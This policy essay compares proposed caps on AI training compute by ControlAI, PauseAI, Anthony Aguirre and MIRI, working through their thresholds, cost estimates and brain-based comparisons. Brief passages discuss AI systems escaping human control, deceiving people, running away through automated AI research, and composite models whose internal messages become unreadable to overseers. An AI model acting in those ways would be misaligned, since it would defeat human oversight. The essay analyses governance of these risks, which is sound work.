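He gives several reasons for this cap. In 1998, the roboticist Hans Moravec extrapolated the growth of computing power and predicted that machines would match the human brain in the 2020s. GPT-4 scored in the 90th percentile on the American bar exam and the 88th on the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. Some leading AI researchers expected human-level AI within a few years. New methods kept making models stronger with the same amount of compute. The vast majority of AI development needed far less than 10^24 FLOP.

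These reasons support a low cap, but not specifically 10^24. Moravec put the brain's speed at about 10^14 instructions per second. If one loosely treats an instruction as a FLOP, a brain performs 3 × 10^21 FLOP in a year and needs about 300 years to reach 10^24. Twenty years of human learning would take 6 × 10^22 FLOP and support a cap sixteen times lower. The exam results count against using GPT-4 as the safe level, because Miotti cites them as evidence that AI was already too close to human ability. He also reverses the effects of setting the threshold too low and too high, writing that a low threshold could let someone develop human-level AI outside the international laboratory and a high one would delay safe work.

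The accompanying *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* goes further than a pause on training, because Article II requires states to prohibit the "possession and use" of systems above 10^24 FLOP as well as their development. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to withdraw GPT-4. A system at the draft's lower "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP would take about $1,000 of computing at the recent price of one dollar per 10^18 FLOP.

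The treaty draft also defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, but developers now mostly train in 16 or 8 bits. If an inspector converts in proportion to the number of bits, the cap becomes 2 × 10^24 operations in 16-bit format. On a literal reading, 16-bit operations do not count, and a developer could train a model of any size without reaching the cap.

Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024. They want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for at least 20 years, first through national laws and then through international institutions. Koopmanschap and Barten list a plan under Miotti's name that requires regulation above 10^25 FLOP and prohibits training above 10^27. This is presumably *A Narrow Path*, since ControlAI's later briefs use the same 10^25 threshold, while Miotti's 2023 papers use different ones.

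If so, his cap rose a thousandfold in a year, and the level at which regulation starts rose ten-thousandfold. This is probably because a cap of 10^24 had become much harder to propose. By late 2024, several companies were selling models far above it, and the EU had just written 10^25 into law. One reader of the online summary thought the main weakness was that monitoring large data centres does little to stop improvements in algorithms. That is a serious problem for a plan meant to last 20 years.

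In its 2025 briefs for governments, ControlAI keeps 10^25 FLOP as the threshold for a training licence and gives no reason for the number. It proposes no compute cap in the briefs and relies instead on its list of forbidden capabilities. It wants the regulator to cover models above "certain compute thresholds and general intelligence benchmarks" but names no benchmark, so a developer cannot tell whether a model below 10^25 FLOP might need a licence because of a test score. The regulator's board would define the thresholds, so 10^25 FLOP is only a starting value. The American version uses the same figure.

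| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Approval or safeguards required above | Prohibition relative to GPT-4 (2.2 × 10^25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Taking control* and the treaty draft, 2023 | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP (treaty draft only) | 1/22 |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2024, as Koopmanschap and Barten appear to record it | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 45 times |
| ControlAI briefs, 2025 | no compute figure | 10^25 FLOP | – |
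| PauseAI, 2025 | 10^25 FLOP, unless safety is guaranteed | 1 billion parameters (example) | a little under half |

PauseAI and ControlAI therefore share the number 10^25, but only PauseAI uses it as a cap.

### The case for stopping at an existing model

The argument for a limit at GPT-4's level is roughly that people have used GPT-4 since 2023 without a catastrophe, but models become more capable, and so more dangerous, as training compute rises. On this view, training runs up to GPT-4's size are tolerable, and anyone who wants to go beyond that size should first prove that the result will be safe.

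Neither PauseAI nor ControlAI sets the argument out in full. The premise that GPT-4's level is tolerable has to be inferred from where PauseAI draws its line, but the demand for proof is explicit. The signatories of the 2023 letter wrote that developers should be confident a system's risks are manageable before they build it, and that they need stronger justification the greater its potential effects. In *Taking control*, Miotti argues that other dangerous industries already work this way, citing nuclear regulators' numerical limit on the added cancer risk near a reactor.

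The argument has practical advantages even if GPT-4's level is not exactly safe. Nobody has to predict the size at which models become dangerous or give up a product. A limit at the level of the newest model also treats competitors fairly evenly, because it forces no company far behind the leader. But that was true of GPT-4's level only while GPT-4 was the newest model.

### What GPT-4's record shows

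A lack of catastrophes is weak evidence of safety when there have been few models. If none of *n* comparable models has caused a catastrophe, statisticians can say with 95 percent confidence only that the chance per model is below about 3 ÷ *n*. For 60 models, that bound is 5 percent. In the invented example that compared filters and caps, a cap was worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe exceeded one in 9,000. Showing that the chance is lower than that would take about 27,000 models without a catastrophe.

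The better evidence for GPT-4's safety is that it lost track of long tasks and made frequent errors, so it was unlikely to be able to escape human control. But these are limits on GPT-4's abilities, and we can infer little from them about another model trained with the same number of operations.

The record also depends on how OpenAI released GPT-4. OpenAI kept the weights and ran the model on its own servers, so it could add safeguards or withdraw the model. A developer who publishes the weights of an equally large model can do neither. People also find new abilities in old models, and the 2023 treaty draft mentions new prompting techniques as one reason dangerous systems will need less compute over time.

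### Same compute, stronger model

Compute predicts ability fairly well when one developer trains models of different sizes with the same methods, but much less well across models from different years. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, and describes both as near-frontier models. Each took less than a quarter of GPT-4's compute.

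GPQA Diamond, a harder exam than MMLU, shows how much better newer models are than GPT-4 at science questions. It has 198 graduate-level questions with four choices each, so guessing yields 25 percent. GPT-4 answered about 36 percent correctly, while DeepSeek reported about 71 percent for R1 and OpenAI reported 80 percent for gpt-oss-120B. Both newer models had extra training in working through problems step by step, and an exam score is only a rough measure of danger. But both models comply with PauseAI's compute limit, which was inspired by GPT-4, and far outperform GPT-4 on this exam.

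Both date from 2025, and the gap is probably wider for a model trained in 2026. Epoch AI has estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to 10^25 × 3^4, or about 8 × 10^26 FLOP, in 2022, when OpenAI trained GPT-4. A fixed limit of 10^25 would therefore let developers build models that the 2023 signatories would have called more powerful than GPT-4. This is the strongest objection to the argument, because GPT-4's record can justify only a limit on ability, not one on compute.

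PauseAI's MMLU test is an attempt to limit models by capability, with a threshold of 86 percent. DeepSeek-V3 passed that threshold with 3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, so PauseAI's rule would block most new general-purpose models, even those trained with far less compute than its compute limit allows. The compute limit would then matter mainly as a backstop for inspectors, who can estimate a training run's FLOP far better than the resulting model's exam score.

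### Larger models since GPT-4

By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained since 2023 with over 10^25 FLOP. Companies announced about two such models a month during 2024. At that pace, the total would reach about 62 after another 16 months, in October 2026. At twice that pace, it would reach about 94.

Epoch AI's forecast of around 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 provides a rough check. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it grows tenfold in about 1.4 years (log 10 ÷ log 5). The count above 10^25 FLOP should therefore have reached 30 about 17 months earlier, in August 2025, which is close to what Epoch AI found. A fair estimate for October 2026 is 60 to 95 models above 10^25 FLOP, though the true number could be higher because many developers do not disclose their compute.

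These models are a problem for an argument that relies on GPT-4's record. None of them has caused a global catastrophe, and the largest known training run, Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, used over 20 times as much compute as GPT-4. If causing no catastrophe makes a model's size tolerable, the limit should now be about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and it should rise again after every larger model that does no great harm. Such a rule would not stop anyone from training larger models until one had caused a catastrophe.

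If supporters of the GPT-4 limit reply that the companies were lucky and that luck isn't proof, they can't treat GPT-4's clean record as proof either, and they have no reason to prefer its size to a smaller one. MIRI's researchers avoid this problem. They believe that current frontier models are not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, but they would cap new training far below them to leave a margin for better methods.

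Requiring proof of safety above the limit is easier to defend, since it doesn't depend on the limit being exactly right, but it is unclear what would count as proof. Miotti suggests, among other things, a convincing case that the system cannot deceive people on its own, and evidence that getting around its safeguards would cost an attacker more than, say, $100,000. He offers these only as illustrations and admits that nobody yet knows how to show that advanced systems are safe.

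### What a limit of 10^25 FLOP would do now

PauseAI's rule restricts new training, so companies could keep using existing models that pass PauseAI's separate checks on deployment. Taken alone, the compute limit would force the developer of a model like Grok 4 to train the next one with a fiftieth of the compute, but the developer could still use everything it has learned since 2023. Progress would slow a lot, but the newest permitted model would be much stronger than GPT-4.

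ControlAI's licence would bring a regulator 24 to 48 applications a year worldwide, since two to four new models a month exceed 10^25 FLOP. A small expert staff could examine that many properly. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 would fall below the threshold and face only ControlAI's bans on particular capabilities. This weakness is tolerable for a licence, provided the board lowers the threshold as methods improve.

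A long pause at a fixed level could also lead to a sudden jump in training compute when it ends. The AI researcher Nora Belrose, quoted at length in PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures*, argues that chips would keep improving during the pause. If their performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, it grows 16-fold in ten years. A company that could afford 10^25 FLOP when the pause began could then buy 1.6 × 10^26 for the same money, and all developers could make that jump at once. PauseAI considers the concern serious but doubts that such a jump is likely. It supports pausing the relevant hardware improvements as well.

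## A limit set above the largest existing models: Anthony Aguirre's 10^27 FLOP

In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes that every country hosting AI systems forbid more than 10^27 FLOP of training compute, about 48 times the amount used for GPT-4 and a hundred times PauseAI's limit. He explains in a short note that this is more than any system had used until then, and that better knowledge of how capability grows with compute might justify a larger or smaller number. He treats 10^27 as a starting value that governments can adjust.

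In an early note in his essay, Aguirre measures compute in 16-bit operations but leaves open how to convert from other formats. If regulators converted in proportion to the number of bits, a developer training in 8-bit format could perform 2 × 10^27 operations and stay within the cap. Aguirre also counts computation beyond the final training run, such as that spent preparing data, so a model is closer to his cap than most published estimates suggest.

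The number is Aguirre's own, since the Future of Life Institute's open letter of 2023 gave none.

### A tenfold rise in six months

Aguirre first posted the essay in 2023 and has revised it since. In the September 2024 version, his worked example capped training at 10^26 FLOP, which he then wrote as 100 yottaFLOP (one yottaFLOP is 10^24 FLOP). One step of the example refers to "the N yottaFLOP limit", so he had probably written the procedure before he chose a number. By March 2025 he had raised the cap to 10^27 FLOP. The table compares each version's cap with the largest model of the time, taken from a list that Epoch AI compiled in 2025.

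| | September 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Cap on inference speed | 10^16 FLOP/s | 10^20 FLOP/s |
| Registration of training runs | above 10^25 FLOP | above 10^25 FLOP |
| Largest model on Epoch's list | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5 × 10^25 | Grok 3, 4.6 × 10^26 |
| Training cap ÷ largest model | 2 | 2.2 |

The margin between the cap and the largest model hardly changed, because the cap rose about as much as the models did. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, five months after Aguirre proposed 10^26 FLOP. Its training compute was more than four times that limit, or three times on a lower estimate of 3 × 10^26. A month later, Grok 3 was within Aguirre's new limit of 10^27. He does not say that Grok 3 prompted the change. His 2025 text still puts the models of the day at 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, so he may have thought the new cap was at least ten times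 the compute of the largest model.

His reasoning changed as well. In 2024 he argued that AI development should stop at its present level because nobody knows how far it can go before people lose control for good, and the real threshold might be the next generation of models or the one after. He added that the race gets harder to interrupt over time, and that a company that has spent heavily on a system will want to use it even if it looks unsafe. In the 2025 chapter that sets the cap, he keeps only the last of these points, in a note on precaution, and justifies the number by noting that it is larger than anything yet trained. The 2024 example asked companies to stop larger runs "indefinitely", a word the 2025 version omits.

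### What the cap is for

As Aguirre raised the cap, he narrowed its purpose. In 2024 he wanted compute limits to prevent superhuman general-purpose AI and called them a "first and foundational step". In 2025 he distinguished "full AGI", which performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, from superintelligence, which goes beyond that, and aimed the caps mainly at superintelligence. *Keep the Future Human* describes a compute limit as a blunt tool. Aguirre thinks it is unlikely to prevent an AGI powerful enough to cause social disruption or acute danger unless the limit is "quite low".

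For systems below the cap, he relies on strict liability and his tiers of safety rules. He expects companies whose leaders are personally at risk not to build full AGI until they can make it controllable. The cap is a backstop in case they build something much stronger anyway. The essay is slightly inconsistent here, because the caption to its summary diagram also lists avoiding full AGI as an effect of the caps.

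A backstop at 10^27 FLOP works only if superintelligence needs more compute than that. Grok 4 was some evidence for this in 2025, because it used an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP and was plainly not superintelligent. A model with twice its compute and the same methods would probably not have been either. But methods are improving, and Epoch AI has estimated that they become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, 10^27 FLOP in October 2026 is equivalent to about 4 × 10^27 FLOP in July 2025, when Grok 4 came out. That is eight times Grok 4's compute, so Grok 4 is much weaker evidence about what such a model could do.

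Aguirre expects superintelligence to come from a runaway that starts once AI systems are as good as human researchers at AI research, and he adds that it has arguably begun. This is a further difficulty for the cap, because such systems could keep finding better methods while every training run stayed under it. The cap should slow the runaway by limiting the size of each new model, and his speed limit on inference would slow it further, but neither would stop it. As a limit on such a runaway, 10^27 is a reasonable first number for 2025, but only if someone lowers it regularly.

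### Where the largest models stand

No published estimate puts any model above 10^27 FLOP, and the largest known run is still Grok 4.

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Share of Aguirre's cap | Quality of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 50% | uncertain, based on vague public statements |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 46% | "high-precision" |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 15% | "speculative" |
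| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 6% | "low-precision" |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2% | "low-precision" |

The labels in quotation marks are Epoch's. The top two rows are hard to reconcile because xAI presented the first phase of Grok 4's training as the same size as Grok 3's, so Epoch's figures leave only 4 × 10^25 FLOP for the reinforcement learning that followed. At least one of the two figures is probably wrong. For GPT-4.5, the later list's estimate of 10^26.6 FLOP, or about 4 × 10^26, is six times the figure in the table.

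Where a developer discloses too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its test scores. For each test, Epoch fits a curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches the new model's score. The final estimate is the median over all the tests. When Epoch tried the method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent range of 1.1 to 5. It put DeepSeek-V2 at 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. A model estimated at 5 × 10^26 FLOP would be over the cap if the estimate were too low by a factor of 2.2.

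Epoch does not use the method on "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, because their scores may relate to training compute in a different way. For this or similar reasons, eight of the 33 models on its 2025 list have no estimate, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most leading models of 2026 are reasoning models, and their developers publish little about training, so outsiders can hardly estimate their training compute.

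What remains is extrapolation. At fivefold growth a year, for which Epoch AI gives a 90 percent range of four to six, the fifteen months since Grok 4 lead to

5 × 10^26 × 5^1.25 ≈ 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP

for the largest run of October 2026, and between 2.8 and 4.7 × 10^27 at the two ends of the range. Counting from Grok 3, the first model that Epoch AI puts above 10^26 FLOP, gives a later date. A tenfold increase takes about 17 months, so the first model above 10^27 would have come around July 2026.

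There are reasons to expect a delay. Transformer quotes an estimate by the Epoch researcher Josh You that a 10^27 run needs at least 200,000 GPUs and probably more. If these are H100s at 40 percent utilisation, the run takes

10^27 ÷ (200,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or 145 days.

GPT-4 reportedly took 90 to 100 days to train. To finish a 10^27 FLOP training run in 100 days, a developer would need about 290,000 H100s, more than half of the 500,000 GPUs that You thinks OpenAI had at the start of 2025. Companies also needed those chips to serve their customers, and they had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Transformer presents both constraints as temporary. The data centre at New Carlisle could now complete the run in about six weeks.

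On this evidence, a model above 10^27 FLOP probably exists by now. But the largest run could plausibly still be slightly below the limit, since OpenAI apparently trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5.

### What the cap would do if governments adopted it now

If no model has passed 10^27 FLOP, the cap would not restrict any company at first. xAI could double the training compute of Grok 4 and would then have to stop scaling. A company that had only matched GPT-4's training compute could still increase its own 48-fold, so the cap would let companies that are behind catch up.

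If the largest training run used 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP, its developer would have to train its next model with about a quarter of that compute. It might also have to withdraw its current model. The table of tiers in *Keep the Future Human* prohibits both training and deploying any model above the cap, and the chapter describes the cap as a limit on the compute behind any model output. The pause in Aguirre's worked example, however, covers only new training runs. Governments would have to choose between these two versions, and for a company with hundreds of millions of users that choice would matter far more than the exact cap.

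In this case, Aguirre's reason for choosing 10^27 FLOP would not hold, because the cap would no longer be above the largest existing models. A government that followed his reasoning would have to raise the cap to perhaps 10^28. To keep 10^27, it would need a different argument, for instance that the newest models are already too dangerous.

The cap would be voluntary at first. In the worked example, the US government begins by asking companies that are based in the country, do business there or use chips made there to stop any run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. It urges other countries to do the same and warns them that it may lift the pause if they refuse. Within about a year, companies must register runs above 10^25 FLOP, and chipmakers must build in hardware controls so that large clusters need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. Officials can then check the register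 against the total computation done on the chips. In the last step, the United States, China and the other chipmaking countries sign an agreement, and an international agency enforces the limit. Until then a company could exceed the cap and risk little except its reputation, though Aguirre wrote in the 2024 version that most would probably comply.

A run of this size would be hard to hide from officials because it would use so much electricity. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 used 310 GWh. At the same efficiency, a run of 10^27 FLOP would use 620 GWh, or a steady 180 MW over 145 days.

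The cap would affect almost nobody else. Aguirre's example in 2024 was Nvidia's RTX 4090, then a top consumer graphics card, which runs at 330 TFLOP/s and would need about 96,000 years to reach 10^27 FLOP. Specialised scientific systems also fall far below the cap. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, used about a hundred-thousandth as much compute as GPT-4.

### Objections to a cap this high

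Aguirre accepts that a limit above the largest existing models allows the race to go on, and he leaves systems below the limit to liability and regulation. But he also says that the rules needed for large-scale risks may take longer than the world has, noting that the EU AI Act came into force about three and a half years after it was proposed. Liability can start sooner, but it deters companies only from harms that leave somebody to sue, and Aguirre himself writes that it is not the right mechanism for preventing large-scale risks. In the interim, he would let judges halt clearly dangerous projects, but a judge would have to recognise the danger in time, usually from evidence that the developer holds. For several years, then, companies could legally train an AGI, which Aguirre himself considers a grave danger, with little to stop them except the fear of lawsuits.

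It is also unknown whether superintelligence needs more than 10^27 FLOP. The crude comparison with the brain gave 6 × 10^22 FLOP for twenty years of human learning, and the cap allows about 16,000 times as much. This shows that no law of nature puts the requirement above the cap, though 10^27 may still not be enough, because today's training methods learn far less efficiently than people do. Aguirre answers that governments can adjust the figure and should be cautious, but a cautious figure would be lower than his. In 2024 he warned that the next generation of models might already be the real threshold. Compute grew about 70-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and the cap allows 48 times GPT-4's compute, which is most of another generation.

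A developer could also get around the cap by connecting many smaller, legal models. Aguirre raised this himself in 2024, along with the more remote possibility of a superhuman system written entirely in ordinary code. He considers combined models the lesser danger because people can read the messages between the parts if the designer keeps them in human language, and no single part has to be both very general and superhuman. He admits that this safety depends on deliberate design. Companies under competitive pressure might prefer combinations that are faster and harder to read. Aguirre would discourage this but does not say how to prevent it.

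Aguirre argues that better training and better data would make considerably more capable systems possible at the same level of compute, and that most of what people want from AI would still be available under the cap. But he worries that the same progress would weaken the limit. He cites a study of image recognition in which the compute needed for a given performance fell 2.5-fold each year, and concludes that at such a rate a compute limit for the most capable systems "would not be a useful one for very long".

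His remedy is to let the international agency lower the cap when algorithms improve. This would be hard, because each cut would take permitted products away from companies that had invested in them and would need the consent of the governments that host those companies. The figure has been revised only once so far, upwards, in Aguirre's own essay.

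## A limit set below existing models: MIRI's 10^24 FLOP

MIRI's researchers would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is a thousandth of Aguirre's cap and about a five-hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute. The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 also includes two lower figures.

| Figure | Rule | Approximate cost of a run this size | Time on 16 H100s |
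|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | nobody may train a new model with more | $1 million | 2 years |
| 10^23 FLOP | nobody may use more to post-train an existing model | $100,000 | 10 weeks |
| 10^22 FLOP | developers must declare larger runs and get approval | $10,000 | 1 week |

The costs use the earlier rate of one dollar per 10^18 FLOP. The times are for the largest cluster the draft allows outside monitored facilities, running 8-bit arithmetic at 50 percent utilisation.

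MIRI also puts the cost of a 10^24 run at around a million dollars, based on October 2025 rental prices for NVIDIA's B200 chips. A B200 performs about 5 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, so at 50 percent utilisation the run takes

10^24 ÷ (5 × 10^15 × 0.5) = 4 × 10^8 chip-seconds, or 111,000 chip-hours.

A million dollars therefore implies about $9 per chip-hour. A developer who rents H100s at $2 an hour would pay about $560,000 for the 278,000 chip-hours needed. Thousands of companies and many universities could afford that, but only a few companies could pay for a run at Aguirre's limit.

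### What developers could still do

Companies could keep running any model they trained before the agreement, however large. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025. Many developers have published the weights of such models, so no government could stop people from using them. MIRI's researchers also consider them safe enough to use. People would therefore have better AI than anyone would be allowed to train.

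Governments could still stop developers from improving the old models much. The draft treats any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, which may not exceed 10^23 FLOP. For Kimi K2, which uses about 32 billion parameters at a time, that allows

10^23 ÷ (6 × 3.2 × 10^10) ≈ 5 × 10^11 more tokens,

or 3 percent of the text it first learned from. That is enough to keep a model's knowledge up to date. It is far too little for the reinforcement learning that companies now use to improve reasoning. On Epoch AI's uncertain figures, xAI spent about 4 × 10^25 FLOP on that stage for Grok 4, or 400 times the limit.

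Officials could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology, as in the book's version of the treaty, but in this version either the United States or China could veto any exception.

Under the draft's definitions, anyone who develops AI without authorisation and in breach of the limits is presumed to be trying to create superintelligence. According to MIRI's summary of the agreement, credible evidence of such an attempt could justify sanctions and, as a last resort, a targeted military strike. A company that spent $1.5 million on an ordinary chatbot without permission would face the same presumption as a secret state project. Developers can calculate a run's FLOP before they start, so a company could hardly break the limit by accident, but the severity of the penalty makes it important not to set the limit needlessly low.

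### Why 10^24

MIRI published its reasons with the draft on 18 November 2025. Its researchers want the world to have the most advanced AI possible without a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophe. Setting the threshold too low would waste a great deal of value and setting it too high would be very dangerous, but they say nobody knows how high is too high.

MIRI starts from the claim that nobody knows how much compute superintelligence needs, or how much an AI would need to do AI research by itself. Developers can make forecasts with "scaling laws", which relate training compute to a model's error when it predicts unseen text. They train several small models, plot the errors and extrapolate to a large one. But the predicted error is a poor guide to the large model's abilities. A model that predicts the next word slightly better may or may not be able to plan an experiment. The curves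 also assume fixed methods and fixed data, and both are improving quickly. MIRI thinks forecasts might become reliable once a halt had stopped that improvement, so governments would have the evidence to choose a good cap only after adopting one.

The next premise is that existing models may be close to dangerous abilities. By late 2025, AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models would substantially help novices trying to make biological or chemical weapons. There were also anecdotes of AI speeding up AI development inside the companies, and OpenAI had announced that it planned to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. MIRI's researchers single out automated AI research because their agreement also restricts research into better training methods, and inspectors can interview human researchers but would struggle to find software doing the same work. In *The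 Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett, one of the four who wrote the draft agreement, goes further and counts a model as "catastrophically dangerous" if it could substantially help to build a harmful one, even when it is harmless itself.

The cap also has to allow for delay. MIRI's researchers imagined the agreement taking effect one to two years after they wrote, and by then developers would be able to train more capable models with the same compute. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP two years later would match a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the time of writing.

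Finally, they argue that uncertainty on this scale is a reason to stop early, just as a driver in fog should brake hard when there is a cliff ahead at an unknown distance. One of them had already used this comparison in a talk that August, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025).

The comparison assumes that going over the edge is irreversible, and Barnett explains why. Developers store many copies of a model across many chips while they train it, and the weights of the best open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Even a developer who had deleted every copy could not prove it to a rival government. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, so once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to watch very small clusters as well as large ones.

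These premises support a cap well below the largest models, but they would support 10^23 FLOP as well as 10^24. Choosing between them also means weighing the drawbacks of a stricter cap. MIRI probably based its choice of 10^24 more on the models of 2025. It describes the cap as a little lower than the compute used for DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24), so 10^24 is the nearest power of ten below two good but not leading models. Scher and colleagues say they expect models below the cap to be safe with current methods, and that it leaves some buffer in case methods improve.

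MIRI gives more practical reasons for 10^22. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach it, so hobbyists would not cross it by accident, and models of that size have so far seemed harmless. The 10^23 figure is the least well justified. MIRI explains why post-training should have a limit but not why that limit should be a tenth of the main cap.

### Two admitted gambles

MIRI's researchers call both the 10^24 and 10^22 FLOP thresholds gambles. They bet that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to train a superintelligence with the methods and data that exist when the agreement starts, and that 10^22 FLOP will not be enough even if somebody secretly finds better methods afterwards. They need the second bet because inspectors check methods only in runs above 10^22 FLOP.

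The first bet looks good for a treaty that starts soon. Companies had trained at least 50 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, including one with 500 times as much, and none was a superintelligence. The danger comes from better methods, and an example shows how much the lower cap helps against them. Suppose that, with mid-2025 methods, superintelligence needs somewhere between 5 × 10^26 FLOP, where Grok 4 did not reach it, and 10^32. Suppose also that each power of ten in that range is equally likely. Both assumptions are invented. The chance that a run exactly at the cap would be enough is then

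(log₁₀(cap × improvement in methods) − 26.7) ÷ (32 − 26.7),

or zero if the result is negative. Barnett cites estimates that methods improve between 3-fold and 60-fold a year, which over two years means 9-fold or 3,600-fold.

| Cap | Mid-2025 methods | Methods 9 times better | Methods 3,600 times better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (MIRI) | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| 10^25 FLOP (PauseAI) | 0% | 0% | 35% |
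| 10^27 FLOP (Aguirre) | 6% | 24% | 73% |

MIRI's cap does much better than Aguirre's in every column. It does better than PauseAI's only if methods improve very fast, and in that case MIRI's cap is also unsafe. Raising the upper end of the range from 10^32 to 10^40 shrinks all of these chances, and MIRI's falls from 16 percent to 6 percent. But a company that reached the cap could be dangerous without a superintelligence. An AI that could do AI research would be dangerous enough to worry MIRI, and that probably takes less compute.

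The limit on post-training is also a bet, although MIRI's researchers do not call it one. A developer could take the strongest existing model and add 10^23 FLOP of training with approved methods. If today's best models are close to dangerous abilities, this is a shorter route to them than training a new model with 10^24 FLOP. It is also easier to hide, because sixteen unmonitored H100s could do it in ten weeks. The draft would be safer if the limit depended on how capable the model already was.

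### The human brain as a check

Estimates based on the brain do not depend on any AI model, so they offer a separate check on the cap. In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s, about the speed of one H100, is enough to do what a human brain does. Thirty years last about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds, so a person's learning up to the age of thirty takes

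10^15 × 9.5 × 10^8 ≈ 10^24 FLOP.

His colleague Ajeya Cotra reached about the same figure that year in a forecast of when AI would transform the economy. The figure matches MIRI's cap, apparently by chance, since MIRI's researchers do not mention the brain when they explain the cap.

The estimate is very rough. One of Carlsmith's methods gave a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, or 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP over thirty years. That range includes the earlier figure of 6 × 10^22, which used Moravec's lower estimate of the brain's speed and twenty years of learning. It also includes MIRI's cap, PauseAI's cap and the point at which MIRI would require approval, so the estimate can't be used to choose between them.

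A lifetime may also be the wrong thing to count, because a newborn's brain already has a structure that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, and a computer starts without it. Cotra estimated the compute of all that evolution at about 10^41 FLOP, which no computer will perform in the foreseeable future. She gave only 5 percent weight to a human lifetime being the best guide.

Present training methods are far less efficient than people. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day for thirty years takes in about 330 million words. Kimi K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, about 47,000 times that number. By this estimate, training GPT-4 took about 22 human lifetimes of compute, and the model still lost track of long tasks. But the brain spends much of its effort on seeing, moving and keeping the body alive, so a machine that learned only from text and code might need less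 than 10^24 FLOP with good enough training methods.

The comparison therefore gives no reason to think a 10^24 FLOP cap will be safe forever. If anyone found a method that learned as efficiently as a person, a legal training run could produce something like a human expert, and its owner could run many copies. Present methods are far from that. Grok 4 used about 500 human lifetimes' worth of compute without matching people at everything, so methods would have to become more than 500 times as efficient. That would take at least 5.7 years at a threefold yearly gain (log 500 ÷ log 3), but perhaps only a year and a half at the 60-fold rate. The cap is fairly safe if improvement is slow, but it depends on MIRI's research ban if improvement is fast.

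### Far stricter than existing law

A reader commenting on MIRI's post noted that its cap is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. Politicians may object that existing regulations do not count such models as advanced. The reader supports the cap and suspects that legislators chose their numbers for political reasons rather than for safety. MIRI's researchers replied that they had focused on safety and hoped regulators could use the analysis.

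The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because the laws only require reports and tests. But it does show that the two kinds of threshold will diverge. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP, since the largest training runs keep growing and the threshold is fixed. Raising it makes sense for a rule meant to pick out the few largest models. MIRI wants to stop dangerous models, which will need less compute as methods improve, so its limit would have to fall.

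Scher and colleagues also answer that states have accepted limits below what they already had. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States and other naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. The START treaty of 1991 set limits that required the United States and the Soviet Union to retire more than 4,000 nuclear warheads. MIRI's draft is milder in one respect, because companies would keep the models they have. But governments owned those ships and warheads, whereas private companies build AI. Scher lists this difference in his talk and adds that the world does not yet see AI as dangerous. He also compares the market of about $10 billion for the chemicals that countries banned to protect the ozone layer with NVIDIA's stock market value of $4 trillion. Yearly sales and company value are different quantities, but MIRI's cap would clearly face much greater commercial resistance.

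### What the world would give up

MIRI's researchers accept that their agreement would forgo useful AI, hurt industry and financial markets, and give up the American lead. Nobody could train a general model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3 again. Existing models would stay in use, so people would lose future improvements, though the exceptions would preserve some of these in areas such as medicine.

Scher and colleagues' main reply is that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 percent, while governments impose strict rules on nuclear plants for risks hundreds of times less likely. Someone who accepts anything near 10 percent should be willing to give up the benefits. In the survey they cite, however, 38 percent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at all tasks, so most gave a lower chance.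 A reader who thinks the chance is one in a thousand could reasonably prefer a higher cap, or only a reporting requirement.

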